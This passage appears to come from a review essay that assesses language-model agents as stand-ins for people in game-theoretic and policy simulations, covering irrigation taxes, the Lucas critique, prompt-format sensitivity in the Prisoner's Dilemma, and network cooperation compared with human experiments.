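None of these three studies changes the rewards for a tabular Q-learner and a language model in the same game. Gupta and colleagues list a comparison with agents trained on explicit rewards as future work. Such an experiment would have to allow for the language model's prior knowledge of games. One way to do this would be to let both agents settle under the old payoffs, change the payoffs, and measure what fraction of the distance to its own fresh-start reference each one covers.

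### Payoffs or instructions?

*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to change behaviour in a model of the Amu Darya river basin in Central Asia. Nine households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Water that upstream farmers take doesn't reach farmers downstream or the fish in the lake at the river's end.

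One way was to tell language-model farmers to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. The other was to tax irrigation. Each farmer's tax is τ × its own fields × the total fields it and a neighbour have. If τ = 0.25 and each has five fields, both pay 12.5. If one farmer adds a sixth field, its tax rises by 4 and the neighbour's rises by 1.25.

With this tax, every household had a budget of at least 4,042 after 100 years and could both farm and fish throughout. Without it, the poorest household ended 246 in debt. The instructions had much less effect. Across 18 combinations of model, attitude and simulation method, the poorest household always ended at least 278 in debt. Altruistic instructions left it better off than selfish ones in five of six comparisons.

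Shi and colleagues conclude that payoffs shape behaviour more effectively than system prompts, but no language model chose the moves in their tax condition. A game solver calculated a Nash equilibrium for each pair of neighbours, which guaranteed that the farmers would respond perfectly to the tax. Even without a tax, the solver left the poorest household slightly better off than any set of instructions did. A fair comparison would put the tax into the language models' prompts. Tewolde and colleagues did use contracts to change language models' own payoffs, with large effects on cooperation, but they did not test whether instructions would have worked as well.

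### The Lucas critique

Researchers build many simulations of this kind to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Suppose a researcher observes people in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus of 1.5 and finds that they cooperate 80% of the time. People would probably cooperate less after the bonus ends, but a simulation with the 80% rate built in would still predict 80% cooperation, because that rate doesn't depend on the bonus.

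This problem is called the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. People choose their rules of behaviour to suit their circumstances, so a change in policy also changes those rules. A model that fits past behaviour perfectly can therefore fail when someone uses it to choose a new policy.

Learning agents offer a possible answer, because they can work out new rules for themselves. An early example is the AI Economist, a system for designing taxes in which simulated people adapt to tax rates set by an outer layer. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, generalise this design. Each agent in the inner layer learns a policy

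π(a | o, θ)

Here a is the action, o is what the agent observes about its own situation, and θ describes conditions such as the tax rate. An outer layer changes θ to optimize its own objective, and the agents learn to respond. Because the tax rate is an input to the agent's policy, an agent trained under many rates can respond to a new one without retraining.

In one test, households chose how much to work and save while a government set taxes on income and assets. The government learned taxes that raised total welfare above its level without taxes. Households worked and saved less, consumed more and earned higher wages. A second test comes closer to checking whether the agents adapt correctly. A simulated trader learned one policy for a range of goals, from maximising profit to maximising market share. Evans and colleagues also trained five traders separately, each for a single goal, which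 in effect served as fresh-start references, and the adaptable trader's behaviour closely matched theirs.

This answer to Lucas assumes a fixed goal instead of a fixed rule of behaviour, so it works only if the goal is right. The households' reward depends on consumption and hours worked. If a new tax also made people feel unfairly treated, their goal would change, and the simulation would not include that change. The agents must also be able to observe the relevant conditions, so the answer doesn't work for many silent changes, and they must have trained on a wide enough range of those conditions.

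Conditional policies may also miss hysteresis. A policy that depends only on the current tax rate produces the same behaviour whether taxes have just risen or just fallen to that rate. The past can still affect behaviour through something the agent observes, such as its wealth, but a habit or a loss of trust would have to be modelled explicitly.

Evans and colleagues also fitted agents to prices from a laboratory market with human participants. They adjusted the penalty agents received for processing information, which reduced the average price error to 0.005, compared with 0.013 for perfectly rational learning agents. The comparison used the same experimental data as the fitting, so it doesn't show that the fitted penalties would stay the same under new market rules. If people attend more closely when more money is at stake, the Lucas critique applies to those penalties too.

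Researchers do not fit behavioral rules by hand for language-model agents, but these agents learned from text about how people behaved under past policies. They may repeat that behavior even when incentives change. The simulated economy that seemed to reproduce the job losses of 2020 is some evidence of this.

### The same payoffs in different words

If language-model agents are to predict responses to incentives, their behaviour should not depend heavily on how the experimenter writes the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* tested this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. The prompt told each agent to think strategically and maximise its payoff, and presented these instructions as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

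Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 more per round than those with prose. Defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest possible difference. The agents with the table must have defected in almost every round, and those with prose must have cooperated in essentially every round. Agents with the bulleted list earned 1.46 less per round than those with the table, which implies that they defected in about 27% of rounds.

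The 76-point gap in cooperation mentioned earlier came from comparing prose with bullets in pairs of GPT-5.2 agents. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Describing the game in moral terms also increased GPT-5.2's cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past rounds usually made a difference of less than 10 points.

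The audit kept the payoffs fixed, so it doesn't show whether the effect of an incentive also depends on wording. It probably does in this game, because a bonus for cooperating could hardly increase cooperation among agents that already cooperate in every round, but could have a large effect on agents that usually defect.

### Comparing groups with people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large experiment on people, using language models as the players. Each player had several neighbours in a network and earned 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting on a cooperator, and nothing otherwise, so greed was 3 and fear was 0. In some groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout, while in others the connections changed at random every round.

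The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 from nine open-weight models for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The next table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets. Players in the lattice have 4 neighbours each, and those in the uneven network have between 2 and 16.

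| Network | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The simulated players were usually much more alike than the human players. If cooperation rates in the fixed lattice were roughly bell-shaped for both groups, about 22% of people would cooperate at least half the time, compared with about one in 800 language-model agents. A policy that rewarded frequent cooperators would reach many people but almost no simulated players.

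The language model also responded differently from people to what its neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made cooperation in fixed networks rise and fall more like it does among people, but did not remove the difference in how the model responded to its neighbours.

### Is the right average enough?

Wu and colleagues, cited in Shi and colleagues' irrigation study, argue that simulations should be judged on whether they reproduce collective patterns, not on individual accuracy. This is reasonable for some purposes. A water authority, for example, may need to know total demand but not how much each household uses. A simulation could also correctly predict whether a policy will raise or lower cooperation, even if it gets the level of cooperation wrong.

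The human comparisons only partly support this defence. In the table above, letting neighbours change reduced cooperation among people in both networks. The language model, which was chosen for its resemblance to people, also cooperated less in the lattice, but in the uneven network its cooperation rose by 4.7 points while people's fell by 8.3. A researcher relying on the model would have predicted the wrong direction in one of the two networks, though the simulated results appear to come from single runs, so chance may have played a part.

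The grid search also tests directional accuracy. People earned more in networks where information had fewer steps to travel. The language model showed a clear effect in the same direction only when told to begin at random. With the default prompt, the network had no reliable effect.

A correct average can also hide differences in how populations respond to a policy change. Suppose two populations both cooperate 36% of the time. In the first, everyone cooperates at a fixed rate of 36%. In the second, each person's chance of cooperating is 18% plus half the group's cooperation rate, which settles at 36%. If a designer pays a tenth of each population to cooperate always, cooperation rises to about 42% in the first and 48% in the second. The increase is nearly twice as large in the second because the people who aren't paid respond to the extra cooperation.

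Language models may have particular difficulty imitating people when payoffs change. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, reasoning models explored much as people do while payoffs were stable but fell short when payoffs changed.

Aggregate accuracy is more convincing if a simulation predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to build it. For example, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues could choose a model using only the fixed lattice, then test how well it predicts the effect of changing neighbours. For incentives, researchers would choose the model and prompt using human data from one set of payoffs, record a prediction for another set, and then run the human experiment. Repeating the simulation with several models and equivalent prompts would show whether the prediction depends on the model or the wording.
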